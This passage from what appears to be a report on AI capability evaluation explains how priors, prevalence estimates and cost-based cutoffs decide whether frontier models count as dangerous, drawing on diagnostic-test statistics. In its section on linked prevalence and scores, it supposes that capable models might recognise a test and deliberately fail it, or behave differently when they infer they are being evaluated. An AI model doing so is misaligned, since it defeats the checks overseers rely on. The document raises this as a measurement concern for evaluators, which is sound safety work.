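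The populations also change over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They forecast a steadier number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, with a median of 14 to 16 new ones a year. But those models will probably become more capable each year, so the share with any fixed capability should rise.

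### The reference-class problem

A new model belongs to many classes, such as public models, models above 10^25 FLOP, models from the same developer and perhaps successors of a model with a known record. The share of dangerous models may differ between these classes, and no rule of probability determines which class to use. Statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. Models in a narrow class resemble the new model more closely, but there are fewer of them from which to estimate the share.

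The prior and the score distributions should come from the same class of models. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that the accuracy of a diagnostic test is specific to a population, so a test may be almost perfect in one population but not in another. If an evaluator estimates the share of dangerous models from frontier models, the false-alarm rate must also come from frontier models rather than from small, old ones.

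The evaluator should also avoid defining the class by the score itself. Suppose a model scores 60 on the better of the invented tests, and dangerous models are 7.4 times as likely as safe ones to get that score. If 30% of models with scores like this are dangerous, an evaluator who uses 30% as the prior and multiplies the odds by 7.4 will get a probability of 76%. The right answer is 30%, because that figure already takes the score into account and multiplying by 7.4 counts it twice.

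Prevalence is the share of dangerous models in a population, but the evaluator has to decide about one model and needs a degree of belief that this model is dangerous. If the evaluator knows only the model's class, that degree of belief is the average of the possible prevalences for the class, weighted by how probable each one is.

Two evaluators can give one model the same chance of being dangerous but have different priors for the share of dangerous models. Suppose one is certain that the share is 40%, while the other thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 80%. Both give the first model a 40% chance of being dangerous. If it turns out to be dangerous, the first evaluator still gives the next model a 40% chance, but the second now gives it 80%. The second prior is more realistic when all the models in a generation use similar methods and may cross a capability threshold at about the same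 time.

### Turning a judgement into a distribution

Al-Labadi and colleagues express uncertainty about w as a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. The density of beta(a, b) is proportional to w^(a−1) × (1−w)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). They choose a and b by a method from Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*:

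1. State a lower and an upper limit that contain w with "virtual certainty," which usually means a probability of 99%.
2. Choose the most likely value, m. The midpoint of the interval is a natural choice.
3. Set a = 1 + τm and b = 1 + τ(1 − m), and increase τ from zero until the interval contains 99% of the probability.

When τ is zero, every value of w is equally likely. As τ grows, the distribution concentrates around m. No simple formula gives the right τ, but a computer can find it in a few steps by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

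In one of Al-Labadi and colleagues' examples, the analyst is 99% sure that prevalence is between 0.2 and 0.6 and takes 0.4 as the most likely value. Solving for τ gives 35.9, so a = 1 + 35.9 × 0.4 = 15.36 and b = 1 + 35.9 × 0.6 = 22.54. The mean of beta(15.36, 22.54) is 40.5%.

The value of τ also indicates how much knowledge the analyst is claiming. Someone who began with no opinion would reach the same distribution after seeing about 36 randomly chosen cases, 14 of them positive. An analyst who applies even an interval as wide as 0.2 to 0.6 to AI models is therefore claiming as much knowledge as about 36 definitive verdicts would provide, and evaluators have few or none. Al-Labadi and colleagues also give an example with limits of 0.6 and 0.7, which requires a τ of 601.

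Suppose an evaluator wants a prior for the share of next year's models that will have a certain dangerous capability. The prior covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The evaluator thinks a share of 10% is most likely, is 99% sure it won't exceed 35%, and can't rule out values close to zero. A τ of 20 gives beta(3, 19), which puts 99.1% of the probability below 35%. The mean is 13.6%, higher than the most likely share because the distribution has a longer tail on the right. The prior probability that a single model from this population is dangerous is the mean, not the most likely share of 10%.

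If the evaluator treated this knowledge as worth five verdicts instead of 20, the distribution would be beta(1.5, 5.5). The most likely share would still be 10%, but the mean would rise to 21%. When dangerous models seem rare, more uncertainty usually raises the prior probability that a single model is dangerous, because the true share could exceed the expected value by more than it could fall below it.

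A beta distribution like this is a poor fit when the evaluator suspects that no model has the capability yet, as may be true of CB-2. Beta(3, 19) gives only about a 0.1% chance that prevalence is below 1%. Evans and colleagues recommend considering another family of distributions when the usual one can't represent what the analyst knows. A simple choice is a mixture, which could give a 50% probability to a prevalence of exactly zero and spread the other 50% according to beta(3, 19). The prior probability that a single model is dangerous is then 6.8%. One confirmed dangerous model would rule out zero prevalence and raise the probability for the next model to 17%.

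### When data can update the prior

Whether data on dangerous and safe models can update the prior for w, the prevalence of dangerous models, depends on how the evaluator samples them. Al-Labadi and colleagues distinguish between drawing a random sample from the whole population and drawing separate samples from those with and without the condition. The number of dangerous models in a random sample depends on w, but with separate samples the researcher decides how many of each to collect, so the counts carry no information about w. The evaluator can still use separate samples to learn how each group scores, but has to keep the original prior for w.

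With a random sample and a definitive test, the update is simple addition:

beta(a, b) becomes beta(a + number dangerous, b + number safe)

If the evaluator in the invented case sampled ten models and found three dangerous, beta(3, 19) would become beta(6, 26), and the mean would rise from 13.6% to 18.8%. If the evaluator had instead gathered ten dangerous and ten safe models to study their scores, adding them to the prior would be a mistake. It would give beta(13, 29) and raise the mean to 31% only because the evaluator chose equal numbers.

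Most AI evaluations fit neither description, since developers test the models they are about to release or already suspect. The results are informative about other models chosen for testing in the same way, but not about frontier models in general. To draw a random sample, an evaluator would need a list of the population. The research group Epoch AI identifies models above 10^25 FLOP by reviewing releases from developers with enough hardware and by searching public benchmarks for scores matching those of models known to be that large. The benchmark search could miss a large model that performs badly or has no published scores.

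The evaluator can also check whether new data conflict with the prior. In the invented case, beta(3, 19) implies about an 18% chance of finding three or more dangerous models in a sample of ten, so three would be unsurprising. The chance of finding five or more is only 2.2%, so five would suggest that the prior was wrong. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building and checking priors, applies this kind of test to a clinical trial in which 18 of 40 patients had responded at an interim analysis. The analysts had decided in advance to reassess their prior if the probability was below 5%. It was 50%, so they kept the prior.

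*Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) describes a test for pneumonia in patients on ventilators and applies a check of this kind to the prior for prevalence, which came from an observational study at a single center. Among 150 new patients, the number with pneumonia was in the 99th percentile of what the prior predicted. The paper treats this as some evidence of conflict between the prior and the new data, and suggests a prior that doesn't rely on that center. A prior based on one AI developer's models could fail in the same way when an evaluator applies it to another developer's models.

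A strong prior can also hide a conflict with the data if the evaluator looks only at the updated mean. In Al-Labadi and colleagues' example, the prior has limits of 60% and 70%, and a random sample of 100 contains 68 positive cases. The mean rises only from 65.0% to 65.4%, because the prior counts for about six times as much as the data. The researchers instead report the value that the data support most strongly, 68%, and a range of supported values from 64.7% to 71.2%. Since this range extends above 70%, they conclude that the original upper limit was too strict.

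### Correcting for an imperfect test

Without a definitive test, evaluators can still count how many models score above a cutoff, but this count includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If q is the share of models that score above the cutoff, then

q = w × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − w) × false-alarm rate

Solving for w gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

w = (q − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

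With a cutoff of 45, the weaker invented test has false-positive and false-negative rates of 31% each. If 35% of models score above the cutoff, the estimated share of dangerous models after correcting for these errors is only about 11%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula breaks down when the two error rates add up to 1. Dangerous and safe models are then equally likely to be flagged, so q is the same whatever the prevalence. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a prevalence of about −8% if only 28% of models scored above 45. Unless such a result is due to chance in a small sample, at least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong for that population.

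The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number less than 1. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 models at random from a much larger population in which 10% are dangerous. With a definitive test, the standard error of the estimated prevalence would be about 5 percentage points. With the better of the two invented tests and a cutoff of 50, it would be about 11 points, and with the weaker test, about 23. These figures assume the evaluator knows the error rates exactly.

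Unknown error rates cause a more serious problem. Suppose again that 35% of models score above 45 on the weaker test. The corrected prevalence would be 23% if the false-alarm rate were 25% instead of 31%, and zero if the rate were 35%. Estimating a false-alarm rate to within a few points would take hundreds of models known to be safe and similar to the ones under test.

Edwards and colleagues show how much a small validation sample can matter. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The researchers corrected this figure using error rates from another study, in which the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the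 variance came from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

A Bayesian version of the correction avoids impossible estimates by giving the error rates their own distributions. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) applies this method to a survey of COVID-19 infections in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive and the estimated false-positive rate was 0.5%. The resulting distribution for prevalence had two peaks, one at zero, because false positives might have accounted for all the positive results. Simpler approximations that assume a single peak can understate this uncertainty.

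When the evaluator knows neither error rate, Lewis and Torgerson explain, there are three unknowns (the two error rates and the share of dangerous models) but only one observed number, q. A high q could mean that many models are dangerous or that the test gives many false alarms, and no amount of data of the same kind would distinguish the two. The evaluator can set priors for the error rates, but the answer will then depend heavily on them.

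Lewis and Torgerson also describe a solution, based on work by Hui and Walter, that uses several imperfect tests. If every member of a population takes three tests, there are eight possible patterns of positive and negative results. Because the total is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent, exactly enough to estimate the prevalence and the two error rates of each test. Two tests also suffice if the researcher applies them in two populations with different prevalences.

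The method assumes that results on different tests are independent within each group, which is doubtful for AI evaluations. If 10% of dangerous models refused every task and so scored like safe models on all three tests, the method would count them as safe. It would then estimate prevalence at nine tenths of its true value and omit those models from its estimated miss rates. Lewis and Torgerson show how to allow for correlated tests, but this adds unknowns, so the researcher needs more tests or more populations.

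### Where a prior could come from

**Verdicts on earlier models** are the most specific evidence about a successor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company decided in July 2025 to treat that product as having High capability in biology and chemistry. If an evaluator thinks such a verdict has a 70% chance of being correct, and the next model is at least as capable, the prior for the next model should be at least 70%. It shouldn't be 100%, because a decision to treat a model as dangerous may be a precaution.

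The safeguards on a model are weaker evidence that it is dangerous than the developer's own judgment of its capabilities. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* notes that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be above CB-1 but below CB-2, and introduced safeguards in response to both conclusions. An evaluator who counted every model with safeguards as dangerous would overestimate the share of models above CB-2.

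Counting verdicts can also mislead when each model is more capable than the last, because each negative verdict lowers the prior even though the models should be getting closer to the threshold. An evaluator who started with a uniform prior and treated Anthropic's five negative CB-2 verdicts, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, as random draws would give the next model a 14% chance of being above the threshold. After ten such verdicts, the chance would be 8%. But Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."

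An evaluator who bases the prior on human testers' judgements and then applies a cutoff to an automated test is less likely to count the same evidence twice. This is one advantage of the reliance on human testers that outside reviewers criticized in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*.

**General capability and training compute.** Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. It is available before anyone tests the model. But a FLOP count doesn't translate directly into a probability of danger, and better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. Kumar and Manning leave out models that other companies modify, for example by adding software that lets them use tools. Compute is best for choosing the reference class, but the evaluator still has to estimate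 the prevalence of dangerous models within it.

**Expert forecasts.** Experts can give a prior when there are no data, but recent forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial with 153 novices before its results were known. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The share of novices who would complete all three core tasks was the main question:

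| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about laboratory work, but there were only 17 of them. An evaluator who relied on this panel would probably have set the prior too high for models from mid-2025.

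Experts made the opposite mistake on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts and superforecasters expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Because the errors go in different directions, an evaluator can't correct for them by raising or lowering every forecast, and it is more reliable to state wider intervals.

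Many forecasts also estimate what might happen if models had a capability, rather than the probability that a particular model has it. The same experts put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures help to estimate the harm from a miss. An evaluator who used 1.5% as the prior would be confusing the risk of an epidemic with the probability that a model is dangerous, and would count the rarity of attacks twice if the cost ratio already allowed for it.

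A *Bayesian network* breaks a risk into linked variables, such as the quality of an AI-written phishing message and the skill of the attacker, and specifies how the probability of each depends on the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to combine test results, records of attacks and expert opinion. It suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a dataset whose size depends on the expert's confidence.

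For example, an expert might estimate prevalence at 10% with as much confidence as 20 observations would justify, which gives a beta(2, 18) prior. If a random sample then contained three dangerous models out of ten, the mean of the expert's distribution would rise to 17%. If the expert had only as much confidence as five observations would justify, the prior would be beta(0.5, 4.5), and the same sample would raise the mean to 23%.

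Other inputs to a network come from questions about particular steps in an attack. In a template from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the respondent reads a description of a benchmark task and imagines a model that can consistently solve that task but nothing harder. The respondent then estimates how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed at one step with that model's help, giving a minimum, a maximum and a final probability. Someone still has to decide what success rate would make the model dangerous.

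A network makes its assumptions visible, so critics can challenge them one at a time, but it doesn't create evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that no objective dataset exists for validating a network for intolerable risks. The evaluator also can't use a network's output as a prior for benchmark scores that are already among its inputs.

### Objections to having a prior

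An evaluator can form a prior even if frontier models are too few, too closely related and too fast-changing for dangerous ones to have a stable prevalence. Deciding about a particular model requires only a degree of belief that it is dangerous, and people routinely form such beliefs about events that have no long-run frequency. The objection that there is no stable prevalence is still a good reason to distrust a precise figure for w.

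The evaluator should learn less from each result when the models are closely related. Suppose ten models all turn out to be safe. If they are independent, a beta(3, 19) prior becomes beta(3, 29), with a mean of 9.4%. If they are versions of just two underlying systems, they are worth little more than two observations, and the mean falls only to about 12.5%. The evaluator can also give less weight to older models to account for rapid change.

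Expert disagreement is harder to resolve. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of forecasts for the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Jackson and colleagues, like *bayprior*, combine experts' views into a single distribution. This is convenient, but averaging can hide a disagreement that matters. If one expert gives a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and another gives 40%, the average of 20.5% represents neither view. Making the decision separately with each prior is more informative because it shows whether the disagreement changes the verdict.

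Shared evidence can also narrow the range of estimates. Forecasts of outbreak risk converged noticeably after Parry and colleagues showed participants the trial's results and each other's predictions. When harmful outputs are rare, a clean red-teaming record barely changes anyone's prior. But Kaur shows that a harmful output that testers can reproduce has a likelihood ratio of about 100 if the procedure has a 1% chance of a false positive. Such a result would raise a prior of 1% to 50% and a prior of 20% to 96%.

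The most serious objection in practice is that a developer can profit from a low prior. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and too often put profits first. Lowering the prior from 10% to 1% reduces the odds of danger by a factor of 11, enough to cancel a fairly strong test result. Outsiders may be biased too. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate some cyber threats to increase demand for security products.

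Any cutoff implies some value of the effective odds, even if no prior is stated, so a developer who omits the prior could choose a convenient cutoff without explaining it. A published prior at least gives critics a number to dispute. It is harder to manipulate if an independent body sets it before anyone sees the scores, states the interval and the evidence behind it, and specifies in advance which results would require a revision.

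## How the prior sets the cutoff when prevalence is uncertain

Statisticians often treat prevalence as known when they derive cutoffs. De Paula and colleagues, for instance, take it from epidemiological evidence or from the needs of the decision. An evaluator of AI models is more likely to have a distribution over possible prevalences, but still has to choose one cutoff.

### Why the mean is enough for a single decision

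Suppose the evaluator has to fix the cutoff c before learning the prevalence w. The expected cost per model has two terms, one that multiplies w by the cost and rate of misses and one that multiplies 1 − w by the cost and rate of false alarms. It is therefore linear in w, a fact that *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes as well known. Now let E stand for the average over everything the evaluator is unsure about. If the costs are fixed and w is independent of the score distributions, the average of each product equals the product of the averages:

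expected cost = E[w] × cost of a miss × E[miss rate at c] + (1 − E[w]) × cost of a false alarm × E[false-alarm rate at c]

The prior for w affects a cutoff's expected loss only through its mean, so two priors with the same mean have the same best cutoff, even if their shapes differ.

On the weaker invented test, safe models average 40 and dangerous ones 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. Both errors are equally bad, and the evaluator thinks prevalence is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Mean prevalence is therefore 25.5%, which gives effective odds of 0.34 and a cutoff of 55.7. At that cutoff, the expected error rate is 22.6%, compared with 25.5% for declaring every model safe.

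The evaluator should average the possible prevalences as probabilities, then convert the result to odds. Averaging the best cutoffs for each prevalence, 91 and 45, gives a cutoff of 68.0 and an expected error rate of 24.8%, barely better than ignoring the test. Because the cutoff depends on the logarithm of the odds, this is equivalent to assuming a prevalence of 9.1%. Averaging the odds is also wrong. It is equivalent to assuming a prevalence of 33.6%, and gives a cutoff of 51.8 and an expected error rate of 23.4%.

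If the costs are also uncertain but independent of w, the evaluator should average the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm separately, then divide the first average by the second. Suppose a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm is equally likely to cost 1 or 100. The average cost of a false alarm is 50.5, so the correct cost ratio is 100 divided by 50.5, or about 2. Averaging the two possible ratios, 100 and 1, would wrongly give a ratio of 50.5.

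### When the whole distribution matters

The shape of the prior matters when an evaluator tests several models in turn and can use what they learn about one to set the cutoff for the next. If the evaluator in the example establishes that the first model is dangerous, a prevalence of 50% becomes far more likely than 1%, and the cutoff for the next model falls from 55.7 to 45.4. If they establish that the first model is safe, the cutoff rises to 60.5. An evaluator who was certain that prevalence was 25.5% would keep the cutoff at 55.7 in both cases.

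An evaluator can also estimate the prevalence from the scores alone if there are enough of them. *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* considers many similar decisions together. It builds on Herbert Robbins's example of two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, the same separation as on the better of the invented tests. With enough cases, Robbins's rule did almost as well as the best fixed rule for someone who knew the proportion of cases from each distribution.

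Estimating prevalence from the average score can require many scores. On the weaker test, the average is 40.1 if 1% of models are dangerous and 45 if 50% are, so about 100 independent scores would distinguish these two cases with 99% reliability. Distinguishing 10% from 15% with the same reliability would take more than 9,000.

Sakata and Kabashima (2021), in *Decision Theoretic Cutoff and ROC Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Group Testing*, study items tested in pools and prove that the best policy compares each item's probability of being defective, given all the results, with a single threshold. In the terms used here, that threshold is 1/(1 + R) for each model in a batch, the same as for one model. They assume a known prevalence. When it is unknown, each model's probability must account for what the other scores imply about w.

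**Prevalence that is linked to the scores.** The proof fails if w and the score distributions are not independent. Suppose the weaker test has an even chance of not working at all, in which case dangerous models score exactly like safe ones. Prevalence is again equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and both errors are equally bad. The best cutoff depends on how the two uncertainties are connected:

| When the test fails | Best cutoff |
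|---|---|
| Only when prevalence is 1% | 55.9 |
| Independently of prevalence | 60.8 |
| Only when prevalence is 50% | 91 |

The mean prevalence is 25.5% in every row. In the last row, the test works only when dangerous models are rare, so hardly any score justifies flagging a model. This could happen if more capable models were more often dangerous and also better at recognizing a test and deliberately failing it. Kaur raises the related concern that measuring a procedure on a reference model known to have the capability will overstate how well the procedure works if the model under test behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated.

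The share of flagged models that are safe is not linear in w. At a cutoff of 55.7, 95% of flagged models are safe if prevalence is 1%, but only 17% are if it is 50%. These shares average 56%, but the probability that a particular flagged model is safe is 37%, because flags are more common when prevalence is high, so a flag is evidence of high prevalence. An evaluator who wants to predict the workload from false alarms should report both shares, since neither possible prevalence would produce a share of 37%.

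Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024), in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, propose a check that needs no prior. They ask how far the true prevalence could be from the estimate before the error in a share, such as the share of flags that are false alarms, became unacceptable. If the evaluator estimates prevalence at 25.5% and can tolerate up to half of all flags being false alarms, the cutoff of 55.7 remains acceptable as long as the true prevalence is at least 17%.

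*Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)* (2023) argues that the natural order is to estimate prevalence before classifying anything. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) distinguishes a threshold fixed in advance from one that adapts to the conditions in which it is used. The benefit of estimating prevalence first depends on how spread out the prior is. In the two-value example, an evaluator who learned the prevalence w could switch between cutoffs of 91 and 45, and the expected error rate would fall from 22.6% to 15.9%, preventing up to 6.7 errors per 100 models.

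Finding out for certain whether one randomly drawn model has the dangerous capability would also lower the expected error rate for the next model, to 20.2%. That is more than a third of the reduction that knowing w exactly would give. More information about w can never raise the expected loss, because the lowest achievable loss is a concave function of prevalence, but it has no value if it wouldn't change the cutoff.

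### Estimating the best cutoff by relative belief

Al-Labadi and colleagues treat the best cutoff as an unknown quantity and estimate it from data, rather than minimizing expected loss over the prior. The analyst sets priors for the two means, the spread and the prevalence. Each combination of these values has a best cutoff, so the priors imply a prior distribution for the best cutoff, which the data update to a posterior. The *relative belief ratio* of a cutoff is its posterior density divided by its prior density. The estimate is the cutoff with the highest ratio, the one whose probability the data raise by the largest factor. The plausible range contains every cutoff with a ratio above 1.

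They tested the method on simulated scores from 25 healthy and 20 diseased cases. The true means were 0 and 1, both standard deviations were 1 and the true prevalence was 40%, so the best cutoff was 0.905. The prior gave a 99% probability that prevalence was between 20% and 60%. The estimated cutoff was 0.715, and the plausible range of 0.316 to 1.228 had a posterior probability of 86%. On the scale of the weaker invented test, the best cutoff is 49, the estimate is 47 and the range is 43 to 52.

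The range is wide, but choosing the wrong cutoff within it raises the error rate only slightly. At the true values, the error rate is 29.5% at the best cutoff, 29.8% at the estimate and no more than 32.4% anywhere in the range, compared with 40% for declaring everyone healthy. A version of the method that doesn't assume normal scores gave an estimate of 0.850 and a wider range, from 0.45 to 1.75.

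Al-Labadi and colleagues also used the 20 diseased cases out of 45 to update their prior for prevalence, which is valid only if the 45 were a random sample. In this simulation, their method gives nearly the same cutoff as putting the sample means, the pooled variance and the mean of the updated prior into the formula for equal spreads, which gives 0.69. In another of their examples, a test with five possible scores, the estimated cutoff was the same whether they fixed prevalence at 65% or gave it a narrow prior centered there.

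The two approaches can differ sharply when the prior has separate peaks. Suppose the evaluator in the two-value example checks one random model and finds that it is safe. The probability that prevalence is 1% rises from 50% to 66%, so the relative belief ratio is 1.33 for a cutoff of 91 and 0.67 for a cutoff of 45. Relative belief selects 91, which flags almost nothing and has an expected error rate of 17.4%. Minimizing expected error gives a cutoff of 60.5 and an expected error rate of 16.5%. Relative belief cannot select 60.5 in this example, because that cutoff isn't the best at either prevalence.

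If the evaluator knows the score distributions but has no data on prevalence, both ratios equal 1 and the method doesn't select a cutoff. The expected-cost calculation still gives a cutoff of 55.7. This situation matters for AI because random samples of models with definitive verdicts hardly exist.

Relative belief is more useful for reporting evidence than for making the decision. Al-Labadi and colleagues want to separate what the data support from what the analyst believed beforehand. They estimate prevalence as the share of diseased cases in the sample, so a developer couldn't lower the estimate by choosing a conveniently low prior. However, someone deciding whether to release or restrict a model needs the cutoff with the lowest expected loss.

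### The probability that no cutoff is useful

Al-Labadi and colleagues also analyzed the same 45 cases without assuming equal spreads. They calculated the joint probability that the dangerous group had the higher mean and that their condition for a finite best cutoff held. The data raised this probability from about 22% to 82.8%, a factor of 3.748. Assuming that the condition held, they estimated the cutoff at 0.739, with the same plausible range as before.

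The probability that some cutoff beats both blanket rules is at most 82.8%, because the condition guarantees only a local minimum. The spreads were in fact equal, so such a cutoff did exist, but given the 45 cases with known diagnoses, the probability that none existed was still at least 17%.

Assuming that the condition holds also makes the later results look better than they should. The estimated error rates then describe only the possibilities in which the test works. An evaluator should keep the other possibilities and report how probable they are:

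1. Draw a prevalence, two means and two standard deviations from the distributions that represent current beliefs, preserving any correlation between them.
2. Calculate Ω, then find the lowest value of Ω × miss rate + false-alarm rate over all cutoffs.
3. Count the draw as a failure unless that value is below both Ω and 1 by at least the cost of testing, expressed in the same units.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and report the share of failures.

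The correction can make a considerable difference to the calculated probability of failure. In the earlier example, the two errors are equally bad and the standard deviation is 15 for safe models and 10 for dangerous ones. Suppose prevalence follows the prior from the simulation, which has a mean of 40.5%. The original condition fails when prevalence is below 30.9%, which has a probability of 11%. But a single cutoff beats declaring every model safe only when prevalence is above about 33.5%, so the true probability of failure is 19%. If the test must also prevent at least one error per 100 models to be worth running, the probability of failure is about a quarter.

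An evaluator in this position should still use the test. A decision made now depends on the mean prevalence, at which the best cutoff has an error rate of about 34.5%, compared with 40.5% for declaring every model safe. The 19% is the probability that the evaluator would regret using the test after learning the true prevalence. The report should include this figure next to the cutoff because it is a reason to find out more about w.

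### When people disagree about the prior

For a single decision, priors with the same mean give the same cutoff, even if their shapes differ. If the means differ, the cutoffs can be far apart. The two experts who gave a model a 1% and a 40% chance of being dangerous would set cutoffs of 91 and 49 on the weaker test if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, so they would agree about any model that scores below 49. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoffs are 45 and 3, and the experts would disagree about the roughly 69% of safe models that score between those values.

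*Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on antibody tests, recommends specifying prevalence only as an interval when data are scarce or vary by region. Results whose verdict changes within that interval then form a third class, for which the analyst can't make a meaningful decision without more information.

A *minimax* cutoff produces a verdict without any prior. It minimizes the expected cost at the worst possible prevalence. Because the cost of a fixed cutoff is linear in w, the worst case is always a population in which every model is dangerous or every model is safe. The evaluator therefore equalizes the cost in those two cases:

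R × miss rate = false-alarm rate

The minimax cutoff makes the expected cost the same at every prevalence. On the weaker test, it is 45 when both errors cost the same, and both error rates are 31%. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 26.4, which misses 0.9% of dangerous models and flags 91% of safe ones.

A minimax cutoff still corresponds to a prior, the one at which even the best cutoff has its highest expected loss. At a cost ratio of 100, that prior is 6%. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the minimax cutoff's expected loss would be about nine times that of the best cutoff, so calling the method neutral would be misleading. Its advantage is that nobody can manipulate the prior, although the parties still have to agree on the cost ratio and the error rates.

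Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, illustrate how pessimistic minimax can be with a company that is planning a marketing campaign but doesn't know what share of people might buy its product. A minimax rule can lead the company to act as if it had no potential customers. They propose instead minimizing the largest *regret*, the difference between a rule's loss and that of the best rule for the true prevalence.

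Using regret instead of total cost matters most when correct decisions have costs of their own. In the lead-poisoning example, a detected case cost $4,361, and even a false positive cost only $168. Under a minimax rule based on these total costs, the worst case is that every child is poisoned, so all of them would be treated. Minimizing the largest regret subtracts the unavoidable costs, so it balances the $1,798 added by a miss against the $105 added by a false positive. The two methods give the same cutoff if the evaluator has already subtracted the costs of correct decisions, as in R, and considers every prevalence from 0 to 100%.

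They differ again if the evaluator rules out some prevalences. In the two-value example, where prevalence lies between 1% and 50%, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Cutoff | Error rate if prevalence is 1% | Error rate if prevalence is 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the prior | 55.7 | 6.5% | 38.7% | 22.6% |
| Average of the two best cutoffs | 68.0 | 1.2% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Minimax | 45 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
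| Smallest maximum regret | 54.7 | 7.7% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Every model declared safe | – | 1.0% | 50.0% | 25.5% |

If an evaluator believes the two prevalences are equally likely, the minimax cutoff is worse than ignoring the test. The regret rule's cutoff is very close to the best one, even though the rule doesn't use those probabilities, but this is partly luck. If the evaluator thought a prevalence of 1% was much more likely than 50%, the best cutoff would be higher, while the regret rule's would still be 54.7.

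Another compromise keeps minimax but limits the range of priors, as *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* proposes. If a panel with a cost ratio of 100 agreed only that prevalence was between 0.1% and 2%, the worst case would be 2%. The cutoff would rise from 26.4 to 37.9, and the share of safe models flagged would fall from 91% to 58%. The panel would have to defend only its upper limit, since the lower one doesn't affect the result.

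### How the cutoff moves as models become more capable

If general capability makes a dangerous ability more likely, the prior should be higher for each new generation of models. Each doubling of the prior odds lowers the best cutoff by 6.9 points on the weaker test and by 3.5 points on the better test, which has means of 40 and 60.

A lower cutoff clears fewer safe models. The figures below assume that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. They compare the weaker test with one on which dangerous models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10:

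| Prior probability of danger | Cutoff, equal spreads | Safe models cleared | Cutoff, dangerous models more spread out | Safe models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68 | 99.7% | 65 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 52 | 88% | 55 | 94% |
| 1% | 45 | 69% | 49 | 81% |
| 1.5% | 41 | 53% | 44 | 65% |
| 2% | 38 | 42% | none | 0% |
| 5% | 28 | 12% | none | 0% |
| 20% | 13 | 0.3% | none | 0% |

As the prior rises, the test loses its ability to clear models gradually if the spreads are equal, but suddenly if they are unequal. In the unequal case, the best cutoff still clears about 44% of safe models at a prior just below 1.95%, but above that prior no single cutoff is better than declaring every model dangerous. An evaluator who began with a prior of 0.1% and doubled the odds with each generation would pass 1.95% by the fifth doubling. A developer might then be surprised that a score good enough to clear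 one model was not good enough for its successor, even though the test had not changed.

The evaluator must avoid counting general capability twice. More capable models may also score higher on the test without having the dangerous ability. The evaluator should therefore use the score distributions of dangerous and safe models at the new model's level of general capability. If both averages rose by five points, the best cutoff would rise by the same amount, which would offset most of one doubling on the weaker test. Using the old distributions with the new prior would flag too many models.

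Low scores may also be weaker evidence of safety than assumed in these calculations. Jackson and colleagues point out that cyber evaluations typically cover narrow skills and establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound provides little of the strong evidence of safety needed when the prior is high.

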